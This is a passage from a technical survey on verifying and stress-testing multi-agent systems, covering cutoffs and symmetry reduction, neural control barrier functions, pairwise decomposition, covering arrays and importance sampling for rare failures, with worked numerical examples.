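With 30 robots, the requirement about two robots covers 870 ordered pairs, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that checking robots 1 and 2 is enough. All the robots are identical and start in the same state, so if robots 7 and 12 could break the requirement in some run, swapping the names would give another possible run in which robots 1 and 2 break it. This is called symmetry reduction. The times below are for the check without a cutoff.

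| Robots | Joint states | Ordered pairs | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | 2 | under 0.1 s |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 870 | 18 s |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 3,540 | 868 s |
| 90 | not computed | 8,010 | over an hour (stopped) |

The software can handle 10⁵⁷ states because it stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them individually. Even so, of the checks in the table, only the one with two robots proves anything about a group of 91.

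Symmetry can also shrink the state space, because only the number of agents in each state matters, as with the mixtures of software versions. Thirty agents with five states each have $5^{30}$, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$, joint states, but only 46,376 sets of counts. With $n$ agents, this reduces the number of states by at most a factor of $n!$, so the saving is modest for a few agents with many states each. Five interchangeable cars with 900 states each would still have about $5 \times 10^{12}$ sets of counts, down from $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ joint states.

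Physical motion has symmetries as well. If a drone's dynamics and policy do not depend on its position, a tester can compute the region it can reach within five seconds from one starting point, then shift that region to any other starting point, for the same drone or an identical one. This fails if the policy receives absolute coordinates or the wind differs from place to place.

### How large a cutoff can be

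Cutoffs can be much larger when agents affect each other more. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studies protocols in which one agent can broadcast a signal that makes all the others change state at once. In one example, a single agent enters an inner cycle of three states and all the others enter an outer cycle of five. Each broadcast comes from an agent in the outer cycle, which then drops out for good, while the agents still in the cycles move on by one state. An agent can reach the target state only when the inner agent and the outer agents are all at the end of their cycles. This first happens after 14 broadcasts, when 14 agents have dropped out. One agent must still be in each cycle, so the group needs at least 16 agents.

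If the target state is a failure, a tester who checks every group size from 1 to 15 will find no failures, although every larger group can fail. Cycles of 50 and 51 states would raise the threshold to 2,551 agents.

Jaber and colleagues note that a cutoff exists for any given system and any safety property (one that forbids some state). If the property fails for some group size, that size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, any size is. It is harder to find a cutoff without already knowing whether the property holds for every size. For broadcast protocols, they infer from an earlier complexity proof that no primitive recursive function of the protocol's size bounds the cutoff. Such functions include towers of exponentials that get taller as the protocol gets larger, so a cutoff that covers all broadcast protocols is too large to be useful in practice.

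Searching backwards from the failure can still decide whether these protocols are safe. For example, the failure might be that at least three agents are in state $s$. Adding agents to a failing group leaves it failing, and in a pure broadcast protocol extra agents never prevent a move. The search therefore only has to track the smallest groups that can reach the failure in one step, two steps and so on. This list always stops growing eventually, and the answer then holds for every group size.

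Backward search can fail when moves have guards, conditions that all agents must meet first, such as having finished the previous round. A single extra agent in the wrong state blocks such a move, so a larger group may be able to do less than a smaller one. Combining broadcasts with unrestricted guards makes safety undecidable. Jaber and colleagues show that safety remains decidable if, roughly, any extra agents can always follow the others into states that satisfy the same guards.

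They also give conditions for small cutoffs, which a program can check quickly. Roughly, an agent must be able to reach the forbidden state without needing another agent to be in some particular state. The cutoff is then the number of agents involved in the failure. For example, if at most two smoke detectors in a network may report a fire, a failure involves three detectors reporting, so the cutoff is 3. For a NASA protocol that coordinates landings at small airports without control towers, the cutoff is 5 and the check takes under four seconds. Across seven such protocols, the cutoffs ranged from 2 to 5 and the checks took between 0.1 and 17 seconds. Without cutoffs, no check with more than nine agents finished within 30 minutes. The aircraft template in the landing protocol has only 24 states, so the proof covers how the aircraft coordinate but not how they fly.

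Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, do not use cutoffs. They note that, for some classes of system, an earlier procedure has to test whether a suitable cutoff exists and gives no answer if the test fails. They instead search backwards from the failure with a solver for logical formulas, and allow several agent templates, with any number of agents of each kind. The search always terminates if the formulas that define the failure and when agents may act have a certain restricted form. In their example, robots attack a position that a cannon defends, and each blast is certain to destroy only one of the robots at its target. One attacker cannot get past a well-programmed cannon, but two may succeed if they reach the same waypoint together.

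Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020), in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols is Easy*, study a different question about agents that interact in pairs. They ask whether there is a cutoff, a number $B$ such that any group of at least $B$ agents can get all its members from a starting state to a final state. A cutoff exists only in some cases. If two agents can finish only by meeting each other, for example, an odd group always leaves one behind, so there is no cutoff. Horn and Sangnier had earlier shown that a cutoff exists exactly when groups of some size $n$ and of size $n+1$ can both finish. Any group of $n^2$ or more agents can then split into subgroups of these two sizes, which finish one after another.

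Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a cutoff exists if all the agents are alike. If one agent is a leader with its own set of states, the problem becomes non-elementary, meaning the time needed outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. A small change in the property can have the same effect. Deciding whether some group can put at least one agent in a given state takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some group can put exactly one agent there is non-elementary.

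### Neural policies in small groups

A template with a few dozen states cannot represent a neural policy exactly, because the policy responds to real-valued observations, so a tester has to reason about the network's weights to verify the policy. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) do this for recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. They express the networks and the environment as piecewise-linear constraints, which are linear formulas that can change at certain thresholds. A solver then looks for a run of $t$ steps that breaks the property. If there is none, the property holds over $t$ steps for every allowed starting state and every allowed behaviour of the environment. The physics of their test environments is not piecewise linear, so they approximate it, and the proofs apply to the approximation.

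Hosseini and colleagues show that properties without a time limit are undecidable in general, although some cases can be solved by finding an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave once inside. They use this method to prove that a policy with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. The proof takes between 5 and 12 seconds, depending on how far the pole may lean. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the check took 41 seconds for one limit on the pole's angle and 7,571 seconds for another, and it timed out at 10,000 seconds for the other two.

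They also compare their method with earlier ones on a simulated lunar lander. They report that it is about ten times faster than the best earlier method at longer time bounds, but in their ten-step results it is about four times faster, taking 396–553 seconds instead of 1,392–2,241. An older method timed out at six steps.

All of those tests have one agent. Hosseini and colleagues use two or four agents that move in a plane with an equal number of landmarks. Each agent's policy has two layers of 8 units. They check runs of up to nine steps, and the time this takes grows almost exponentially with the number of steps. They check whether the first agent keeps returning to a landmark, and whether it reaches one and stays there. Neither property concerns collisions, although avoiding them is part of the agents' task.

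A cutoff cannot extend these results to larger groups, because the policy changes with the size of the group. Each network takes the positions of all agents and landmarks as input, so the input is 16 numbers for four agents and 20 for five. The four-agent policy can't run in a group of five, so there is no family of systems running the same policy at different sizes for a proof to cover.

### A condition on each agent and its neighbours

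Graph neural networks remove that obstacle by processing each neighbour with the same small network and taking a weighted sum of the results, so one policy works for any number of neighbours. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) combines these networks with control barrier functions, an established tool for proving that a controlled system stays safe.

A control barrier function $h$ gives every state a number, and every state with $h \ge 0$ must be safe. The policy then has to keep

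$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. As $h$ approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also shrinks to zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. Suppose two robots that control their speed directly must stay 0.1 metres apart. We can take $h = d - 0.1$, where $d$ is their distance in metres, and $\alpha = 1$ per second. At a distance of 0.5 metres they may approach each other at up to 0.4 metres per second, at 0.2 metres only at 0.1 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres not at all. If the robots need time to brake, $h$ must also depend on their speeds, since two robots can be well apart and still unable to stop in time.

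For groups, the traditional approach gives every pair of agents its own barrier function. A drone surrounded by several others must then satisfy many conditions at once, and there may be no control within the limits of its motors that does so. Zhang and colleagues instead use a single function of an agent's whole neighbourhood, which they call a graph control barrier function. Every agent $i$ must satisfy

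$$\dot h(\bar x_{\mathcal N_i}) + \alpha\bigl(h(\bar x_{\mathcal N_i})\bigr) \ge 0,$$

where $\bar x_{\mathcal N_i}$ contains the states of agent $i$ and its neighbours within a sensing radius $R$, and $\alpha$ may now be any increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The rate $\dot h$ depends on how the neighbours move as well as on agent $i$. A further requirement is that a neighbour at distance $R$ or more has no influence on $h$.

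Zhang and colleagues prove that these local conditions are enough for a group of any size. Suppose $h$ meets them in every joint state, and there is no collision in any state where $h \ge 0$ for all agents. Then a group that starts in such a state never has a collision. An agent can only collide with something inside its sensing radius, so the group is safe as long as each agent's neighbourhood is. While an agent's neighbours stay the same, its $h$ cannot become negative, for the reason given above. Neighbours arrive and leave at distance $R$, where they have no influence on $h$, so $h$ does not jump. Distant agents affect an agent only through its neighbours' movements, and the condition must already hold for all such movements.

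Each robot has a limited number of neighbours because robots take up space. Zhang and colleagues use a sensing radius of 0.5 and a robot radius of 0.05. Comparing areas shows that, on a plane, at most 120 other robots can fit within the sensing radius without overlapping, however large the group is.

### Why the trained function is only a candidate

The theorem applies to any function that meets its conditions, but such functions are hard to construct by hand for realistic drones. Zhang and colleagues train a network to approximate one and call the result a candidate. They simulate eight agents with the current policy and label some of the resulting situations. Training pushes $h$ above zero if an agent then stays clear of collisions for a set number of steps, usually 32, and below zero if the agent is already in a collision. Other situations get no label. Training also penalises any sampled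 situation in which the inequality fails.

The policy is a second network trained alongside the first. For each sampled situation, an optimiser finds the controls that satisfy the inequality while staying as close as possible to those of a simple goal-seeking controller, and the policy learns to imitate them. The optimiser requires the state of every agent, but the finished policy uses only information from the agent's own neighbourhood. Training takes about three hours on one GPU.

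Even a training loss of zero would only show that the conditions hold in the sampled situations. Crowded neighbourhoods are the most obvious gap, because an agent in a group of eight never has more than seven others around it. The requirement about distant neighbours isn't guaranteed either. In the trajectories that Zhang and colleagues plot, a neighbour's weight approaches zero near the sensing radius, but the softmax formula for the weights never gives exactly zero. Staying safe for 32 steps also doesn't guarantee that an agent can stay safe forever.

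The experiments therefore test how well the trained networks work and can't confirm the theorem. Zhang and colleagues ran five simulated environments with 8 to 1,024 agents in an area of fixed size, so the density rose more than a hundredfold. They measured a safety rate (the share of agents that never collide) and a success rate (the share that never collide and reach their goal). They averaged each figure over 96 runs. They report that GCBF+ improved the safety rate by about 5% for agents with linear dynamics and by more than 30% for agents with nonlinear dynamics.

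A second experiment with obstacles used larger areas and linear dynamics. With 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, the success rate was above 98%, so the safety rate must have been at least as high. But these rates are shares of agents, while a failure probability is measured over runs, and a single collision is enough to violate the specification. With 1,024 agents, a safety rate of 98% would mean an average of about 20 colliding agents per run, and even 99.9% would mean about one.

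The results also depend on training choices. In one of the two-dimensional environments, Zhang and colleagues got a safety rate of 100% when they labelled situations by looking 64 steps ahead, and a lower rate when they looked only 4 ahead. The theorem is the same in both cases, but the trained functions differ in how closely they approximate its conditions.

A theorem can also have conditions that nothing satisfies, as happened with an earlier version of the method. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, trained with 16 agents and reported success rates above 50% with more than 1,000. Their theorem covered only a fixed number of agents and required $h$ to be positive in every collision-free state. But agents that need time to brake can be in a collision-free state from which a collision is unavoidable.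 No function meets the requirement for such agents, so the theorem is true but never applies to them. When *GCBF+* retested the earlier method without a step that needs extra communication between agents, its success rate was below 10% in complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, compared with over 55% for the new method.

Turning a candidate into a certificate would require checking the inequality for every possible neighbourhood, including the neighbours' own neighbours, because they influence how the neighbours move. This check would be far larger than any in the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, whose networks have layers of 8 to 32 units, compared with up to 256 in GCBF+. Sampling is easier but gives a weaker result. By the rule of three, 3,000 independently sampled neighbourhoods without a violation show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of neighbourhoods violate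 the inequality, under the distribution the tester sampled from. Since each run passes through many neighbourhoods, runs could still encounter violations fairly often.

### Where these proofs apply

Every method described here needs a model of how the agents behave. Zhang and colleagues assume known equations of motion in which the control enters linearly, so their proof doesn't cover an unmodelled gust of wind or a delayed command. A proof covers a common-cause failure, such as a corrupted map update, only if the model includes it, for instance as an action that changes every agent's state at once. Once the failure is in the model, nobody has to estimate how likely it is. A language-model agent is especially hard to model because its next message can depend on everything in the conversation so far.

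The method of Felli and colleagues doesn't require all agents to be identical. A tester could write one template for each of three software versions and prove a property for every mixture of them at once. The condition in GCBF+, however, holds during operation only if all the other agents follow the policy used in training. A human pilot or another company's drone may move in ways that the calculation of $\dot h$ does not account for.

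Physical space limits the size of an agent's neighbourhood, but this limit does not apply when agents interact through messages. If a hundred language-model agents write in one shared conversation, each has 99 neighbours, and adding another agent enlarges every neighbourhood. The same is true of vehicles that take instructions from one traffic server, even if they are many kilometres apart.

The method must also be able to express the property. A collision is easy to express as a distance between two agents. But each property in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's language mentions a fixed number of agents, so the language can't express the requirement that no more than a tenth of a fleet is grounded at once, since that number changes with the size of the fleet.

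The GCBF+ theorem covers only collisions, so drones that hover in place forever would satisfy it. In the experiments, a smaller share of agents reached their goals as the area became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents increasingly blocked one another and that the trained policy could not resolve the deadlocks. A competing method trained by reinforcement learning kept the share of agents reaching their goals near 100%, but had many more collisions.

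## Testing agents in pairs and small groups

When testers cannot prove anything about a whole group, they can shrink the search for failures by considering a few agents at a time. Decomposition splits a many-agent test into smaller problems, often one for each pair of agents, and combines their solutions. Combinatorial testing keeps every agent in the run but only has to cover small combinations of settings. Either approach can miss a failure that involves more agents than the tester considered together.

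### Solving the junction one pair at a time

In the junction test by Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, a car turns left while others approach. Decomposition splits the problem into four pairs, each made up of the car under test and one of the four background cars. Each pair has 810,000 joint states, so the pair problems have 3.24 million states in total. The full problem has $5.9 \times 10^{14}$, about 180 million times as many. One more background car would add 810,000 states to the pair problems but multiply the size of the full problem by 900.

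For every joint state $s$ of a pair, a program calculates $v(s)$, the probability that a run starting from $s$ ends in a collision:

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a collision} \\ 0 & \text{if the run has ended safely} \\ \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. Each value depends on the values one step later, so the program works backwards from the collisions, a method called dynamic programming. The program stores values only for the grid of rounded positions and speeds, so the results are approximate.

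The tester then runs the simulation again, but no longer draws disturbances with their natural probabilities. The new probabilities are

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

Suppose the other car speeds up with probability 0.01 and otherwise drives normally. A collision follows with probability 0.5 if it speeds up and 0.001 if it doesn't. Then $v(s) = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00599$, and the rule makes the other car speed up with probability 0.005/0.00599, which is 83% instead of 1%.

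The probability of a whole run is the product of these factors, one per step. The $v(s')$ in each factor cancels against the $v(s)$ in the next, so a failing run with natural probability $p$ occurs with probability $p / v(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A run that ends safely never occurs, because its last factor is zero. With exact values, every run from a state where failure is possible would fail, and failures would occur in proportion to their natural probabilities. This rule samples from all possible failures, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely one.

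### Recombining the pairs

To use the same rule with five cars, the tester needs a value for their joint state. Corso and colleagues estimate it with a weighted average:

$$\tilde v(s) = w_0(s)\, v_0(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\, v_i(s^{(i)}).$$

Here $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes the car under test and background car $i$, and $v_i$ is the solution for that pair. The term $v_0$ comes from a small neural network that receives the state of all five cars and learns its own estimate from scratch. Another network sets the weights, which add to 1 and vary with the state, so a car about to enter the junction can get more weight than one that has already left.

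Both networks learn from runs of the full five-car simulator. In each round, the tester uses the current estimate to sample runs, then compares the estimate at every visited state with what happened afterwards. A safe run counts as zero, and a failing run counts as the product of $p/\pi$ over its remaining steps, which corrects for the sampler making rare disturbances common. As the estimate improves, the sampler produces more failures to learn from.

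A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If four cars each pose an independent 10% risk of collision, the true risk is 34%, but no weighting of the four pair solutions gives more than 10%. This underestimate does little harm to the search, because multiplying every value of $v$ by the same number leaves the sampling rule unchanged. It would matter if a tester used $\tilde v$ as a risk estimate and $v_0$ did not make up the difference.

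### What the junction experiments found

Corso and colleagues compared their method with plain simulation and two other ways of sampling. Uniform sampling makes all disturbances equally likely, and the cross-entropy method adjusts their probabilities to produce more failures.

| Sampling method | Failure rate, 2 cars | Log-likelihood, 2 cars | Failure rate, 5 cars | Log-likelihood, 5 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
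| Plain simulation | 0.008 | −0.31 | 0.0011 | −0.44 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | −0.45 | 0.0027 | −0.44 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 | −5.29 | 0.033 | −7.37 |
| Dynamic programming (recombined for 5 cars) | 0.167 | −0.66 | 0.222 | −0.95 |

The failure rate is the share of sampled runs that end in a collision. The log-likelihood measures how ordinary the disturbances in the failing runs were, and values closer to zero mean more ordinary disturbances.

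These failure rates measure how efficiently each method finds collisions, not the risk of collision on real roads. The sampler chooses disturbances to cause collisions, so a rate of 0.222 doesn't mean 22% of left turns end in a collision. Even the rates from plain simulation don't estimate road risk, because Corso and colleagues had no driving data and chose the disturbance probabilities themselves. The rates also leave out the computing time needed to solve the pairs and train the networks.

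The method found failures about 21 times as often as plain simulation with two cars and 200 times as often with five. Corso and colleagues describe the gain over their baselines as one to two orders of magnitude. But uniform sampling, which needs no preparation, already achieved much of that gain. The method's rate of finding failures was only 3.3 times higher than uniform sampling's with two cars and 6.7 times higher with five. Its clearer advantage over uniform sampling is that the failures it finds involve far more plausible driving.

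The log-likelihoods also show some approximation error. Plain simulation gives a fair sample of all failures, and the method would produce the same mix if its values of $v$ were exact. With two cars, however, the average log-likelihood of its failures was −0.66 instead of −0.31, so it sampled unlikely failures too often.

Corso and colleagues also limited the five-car search by letting only one car deviate per step, which left 28 joint disturbances instead of 2,401. The search can find a collision in which one car brakes and another speeds up a step later, but not one that requires both in the same step. Simultaneous deviations are rare under their disturbance model, but they could account for a larger share of failures than of steps, since failures tend to come from unusual driving. The failures that the paper illustrates suit a method built on pairs, because a single background car causes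 the trouble in each. In the two-car scene it speeds up unexpectedly, and in the five-car scene it signals a turn and then drives straight on.

All the cars, including the one under test, followed hand-written rules, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on a learned policy. The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance, so any memory a policy has must be part of the state. Ten on/off memory values in the car under test would raise the number of joint states for a pair from 810,000 to about 830 million. A grid also works best when a car behaves similarly in neighbouring states, and a car controlled by a neural network may not.

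### Covering small combinations of settings

In combinatorial testing, a factor is a setting that the tester fixes to one of a few values before a run, such as the software version on one agent. In $t$-way testing, every combination of values for every choice of $t$ factors must appear in at least one test. A list of tests with this property is called a covering array of strength $t$.

Ten agents that can each run version A, B or C have $3^{10}$ = 59,049 possible assignments. There are 45 pairs of agents with nine version combinations each, so pairwise testing has 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them. The smallest covering array, meaning a set of tests that covers all 405, has 14 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists this figure among the known exact values.

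It is possible to get within one test of this minimum by hand. The construction starts from five tests:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | B | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | B |

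The numbered columns are the agents. Each agent runs version B in two of the five tests and version A in the other three, and no two agents run B in the same two tests. For any two agents, there is therefore a test in which both run A, one in which only the first runs B, and one in which only the second does. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout the table gives five more tests, and repeating the replacement on those gives another five. Together, the 15 tests cover all nine version combinations for every pair of agents.

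*Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2019) uses the same replacement to cover triples. It lists 17 tests for 14 factors, with one column per factor, and the two replacements produce two more tests from each, for a total of 51. Ten agents need only ten of the columns. One listed test, cut to ten agents, is ACCCBBCACA, and the replacements turn it into BAAACCABAB and CBBBAABCBC. The 51 tests contain all 27 version combinations for every group of three agents.

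For ten agents and three versions, their tables also give the best known sizes for combinations larger than pairs. The exact value for pairs comes from Kokkala and colleagues.

| Agents per combination, $t$ | Combinations to cover | Smallest array found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 45 | 39 |
| 4 | 17,010 | 159 | 117 |
| 5 | 61,236 | 483 | 324 |
| 6 | 153,090 | 1,449 | 972 |

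The last two columns differ for larger combinations because, as Colbourn and colleagues note, mathematicians know the exact smallest size only in special cases.

The number of tests grows quickly with $t$ but only logarithmically with the number of agents. To see why, suppose that the tester assigns one of $q$ versions to each of $n$ agents at random. One test contains a given $t$-way combination with probability $q^{-t}$, so after $N$ tests the expected number of missing combinations is

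$$\binom{n}{t}\, q^t \left(1 - q^{-t}\right)^N.$$

If this number is below 1, at least one list of $N$ tests covers every combination. For pairs of agents with three versions each, it first falls below 1 at 51 tests for 10 agents, 91 for 100 and 131 for 1,000. Well-designed arrays need far fewer tests. With two versions each, an exact formula that Kokkala and colleagues cite gives 6, 10 and 14 tests for the same numbers of agents.

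Random assignment performs better than these minimum sizes suggest. Fourteen random tests cover about 81% of the pair combinations on average. If the ten agents are interchangeable, the tester doesn't need a covering array, because there are only 66 different mixtures of three versions, few enough to test them all. Covering arrays are most useful when the agents have different positions or roles.

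### A failure that all the pair tests miss

Suppose ten drones broadcast their distances to nearby obstacles and other drones. Version A of their software sends distances in feet with a unit label, and versions B and C send labelled distances in metres. Only version B relays other drones' messages, and it drops the label when it does. Versions A and B ignore unlabelled numbers, but version C assumes they are in metres. If a drone running A reports an obstacle 300 feet away and a drone running B relays the message, a drone running C will place the obstacle 300 metres from the drone running A, when the actual distance is about 91 metres.

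The error needs a sender, a relay and a receiver, each running a different version, so a test with two drones can't produce it. Even if a tester solved every pair by dynamic programming, the error would contribute nothing to any $v_i$. Only $v_0$ in the recombination formula could account for it, and the networks would have to encounter the failure in runs of the full simulator.

The 15 tests above also miss the error, although all ten drones take part in every one. Each of the first five tests uses only versions A and B, and the replacements produce tests with only B and C or only C and A. The tests cover all 405 pair combinations, but none has all three versions in the air. About 95% of the 59,049 possible assignments include all three, so a single random assignment would probably have given the error a chance to occur.

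Another pairwise array might mix the versions better, but it can't cover every triple, because 14 tests include at most 14 of the 27 version combinations for any three drones. The 51-test array includes all 27, so it would put A, B and C on every group of three drones in every order. It would still miss some failures that need specific versions on four drones. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore describes covering arrays as a supplement to other techniques, such as uniform random sampling.

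*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) recommends testing components exhaustively and the complete system more sparsely. Finding flaws early reduces later testing, and tests of the complete system are more realistic but harder to run. In the drone example, however, even exhaustive tests of single drones and pairs would pass, so only the sparse tests of the group could reveal the error.

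### How many factors real failures involve

Pairwise testing would be enough if real failures rarely needed more than two factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve between one and six. If nearly all failures among the ten agents also involved six factors or fewer, 1,449 tests would find nearly every failure that 59,049 could.

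The share of faults that pairwise tests find varies widely between programs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies that put it between 50% and 97%. They also describe a medical-device error that occurred only when four conditions held at once, including a battery status and exactly 31 elapsed days. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a study of an expert system that planned spacecraft operations. Pairwise tests found over 80% of the flaws in its ability to find a workable plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

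In a summary of six studies, Kuhn finds that no failure needed more than four to six factors, but calls the data "certainly not conclusive". One of the six concerns TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and researchers had planted the errors it examined.

All this evidence comes from conventional software, in which programmers write the conditions explicitly. NIST gives the example of a fault that occurs when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, which involves two factors because the program checks two conditions. A neural network combines contributions from all its inputs, so a wrong action might require small changes in dozens of them. Such failures may be rare, but the figures for conventional software don't show whether they are, so a limit of six factors is an assumption for learned agents.

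The count also depends on how the tester defines the factors, since a server outage that disconnects ten agents can count as one setting or ten.

Disturbances that unfold over time cause another problem for covering arrays. With the disturbances from the junction test, ten agents over 20 steps have 200 factors, each with seven possible values. By the random-assignment argument, about 670 tests are enough to cover every pair of disturbances. But in a typical test, each agent would deviate from normal driving at six steps out of seven. A car that keeps braking may never reach the junction, so a test can include a dangerous combination of disturbances without producing its effect. Covering arrays are better suited to settings that stay the same throughout a run, such as software versions, weather or sensor types. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* similarly uses covering arrays for discrete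 settings and falsification for continuous ones when testing cars with learned perception.

In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine test settings for language-model agents without aiming for full $t$-way coverage. They build each test from a type of harm, an attack method and an environment such as email or code hosting. Many combinations are incompatible or redundant, so for each pair of harm and attack they sample ten environments and keep those where the harm could occur. This tries every harm with every attack, but it doesn't guarantee that every harm is tested in every relevant environment, as a pairwise array would.

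Feng and colleagues' published benchmark has 1,600 test cases across 124 risk categories. When the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of the agent's tool results, average attack success rates reached 93.9%. Like the 0.222 at the junction, this figure measures how well a deliberate search for failures works. At that rate, a tester can find a failure without an unusual combination of settings. Feng and colleagues also test one agent at a time, so their results provide no evidence about how many agents a failure between agents would involve.

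## Estimating rare failures in crowded simulations

The direct way to estimate how often a system fails is to sample runs from the expected operating conditions and count the failures. Measuring a small probability this way takes far more runs than the 3,000 failure-free runs that exclude a probability of 0.001. After $N$ runs, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N P_{\text{fail}}}$ times the failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) therefore gives ten million as the number of runs needed to measure a probability of 0.001 to within 1%. Even a 10% standard error takes 100,000 runs at that probability, and 100 million if the system fails once in a million runs.

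### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws disturbance sequences from a distribution $q$ that makes dangerous ones more common than under the natural distribution $p$, and corrects for this with a weight $w$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\ \text{breaks the specification}\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose a car naturally brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, but does so in half of the test runs. A run with hard braking then gets a weight $w$ of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate equals the true failure probability on average, provided that $q$ gives every possible failure some chance.

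The best $q$ produces only failing runs, in their natural proportions. This is the distribution that dynamic programming approximated at the T-junction. Every run would then have a weight of $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would be enough to find $P_{\text{fail}}$. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that a tester can't construct this distribution without already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$. Even approximating it with dynamic programming requires a state space small enough to list.

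### Why the weights degenerate

If the agents choose their actions independently at each step, the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each agent $i$ at each step $t$:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t^{i}\mid s_t)}{q(x_t^{i}\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose 30 cars drive for 100 steps, making 3,000 decisions in total, and each car brakes hard with probability 0.001 at each step. If a collision happens exactly when one particular car brakes hard at one particular step, $P_{\text{fail}}$ is also 0.001. The tester can alter that one decision or all 3,000.

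| Decisions altered | Braking probability in the test | Share of runs with a collision | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Only the one that matters | 0.5 | 50% | 100 |
| All 3,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 224,000 |
| All 3,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

Doubling the braking probability at every decision produces twice as many collisions but gives a worse estimate than plain sampling. This is because only one of the 3,000 decisions affects the outcome, while each of the others still multiplies the importance weight by a random factor.

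At a braking probability of 0.01, a typical run has about 30 cases of hard braking and a weight of about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. The weights must still average 1, so almost all the weight belongs to runs that hardly ever occur. The tester sees plenty of collisions, but their weights are so small that the estimate is almost certain to be far too low. The standard error calculated from the same runs is also far too small to reveal the problem.

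A decision that keeps its natural probability contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight. The tester can therefore leave most agents' decisions unaltered without affecting the weight, but has to find out which decisions to alter.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns the new distribution by trial and error. The tester first chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as one braking probability for each car. In each round, the algorithm samples runs from the current distribution and keeps the most dangerous ones, typically between 1% and 20%. It then refits the parameters to these runs, using the weights to correct for how it sampled them. If a car brakes hard in 30% of the dangerous runs after weighting, its braking probability becomes 30% in the next round. The threshold for counting a run as dangerous gets stricter until only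 actual failures qualify. The tester then draws a final set of runs and applies the importance-sampling formula.

O'Kelly and colleagues used the method to test a self-driving car among five background cars on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of highway in California. They tested two learned policies, one that relies mainly on LiDAR and one that also uses camera images. Their sampler sets about 500 numbers at the start of a run rather than altering individual manoeuvres, so the product in the weight doesn't gain terms as the run gets longer. These numbers include the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the neural network that drives the background cars. They also kept each change small to avoid numerical problems.

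A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. The claimed speed-up is 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo sampling and 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, though part of the second figure comes from simulating faster than real time.

The gain in precision was smaller, at least for the LiDAR policy. With 100,000 runs and a threshold of 0.14 seconds, the standard error was 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match that precision. But the algorithm had already used 500,000 runs to learn the distribution. A plain sample of all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, so in this case the method used more runs than it saved.

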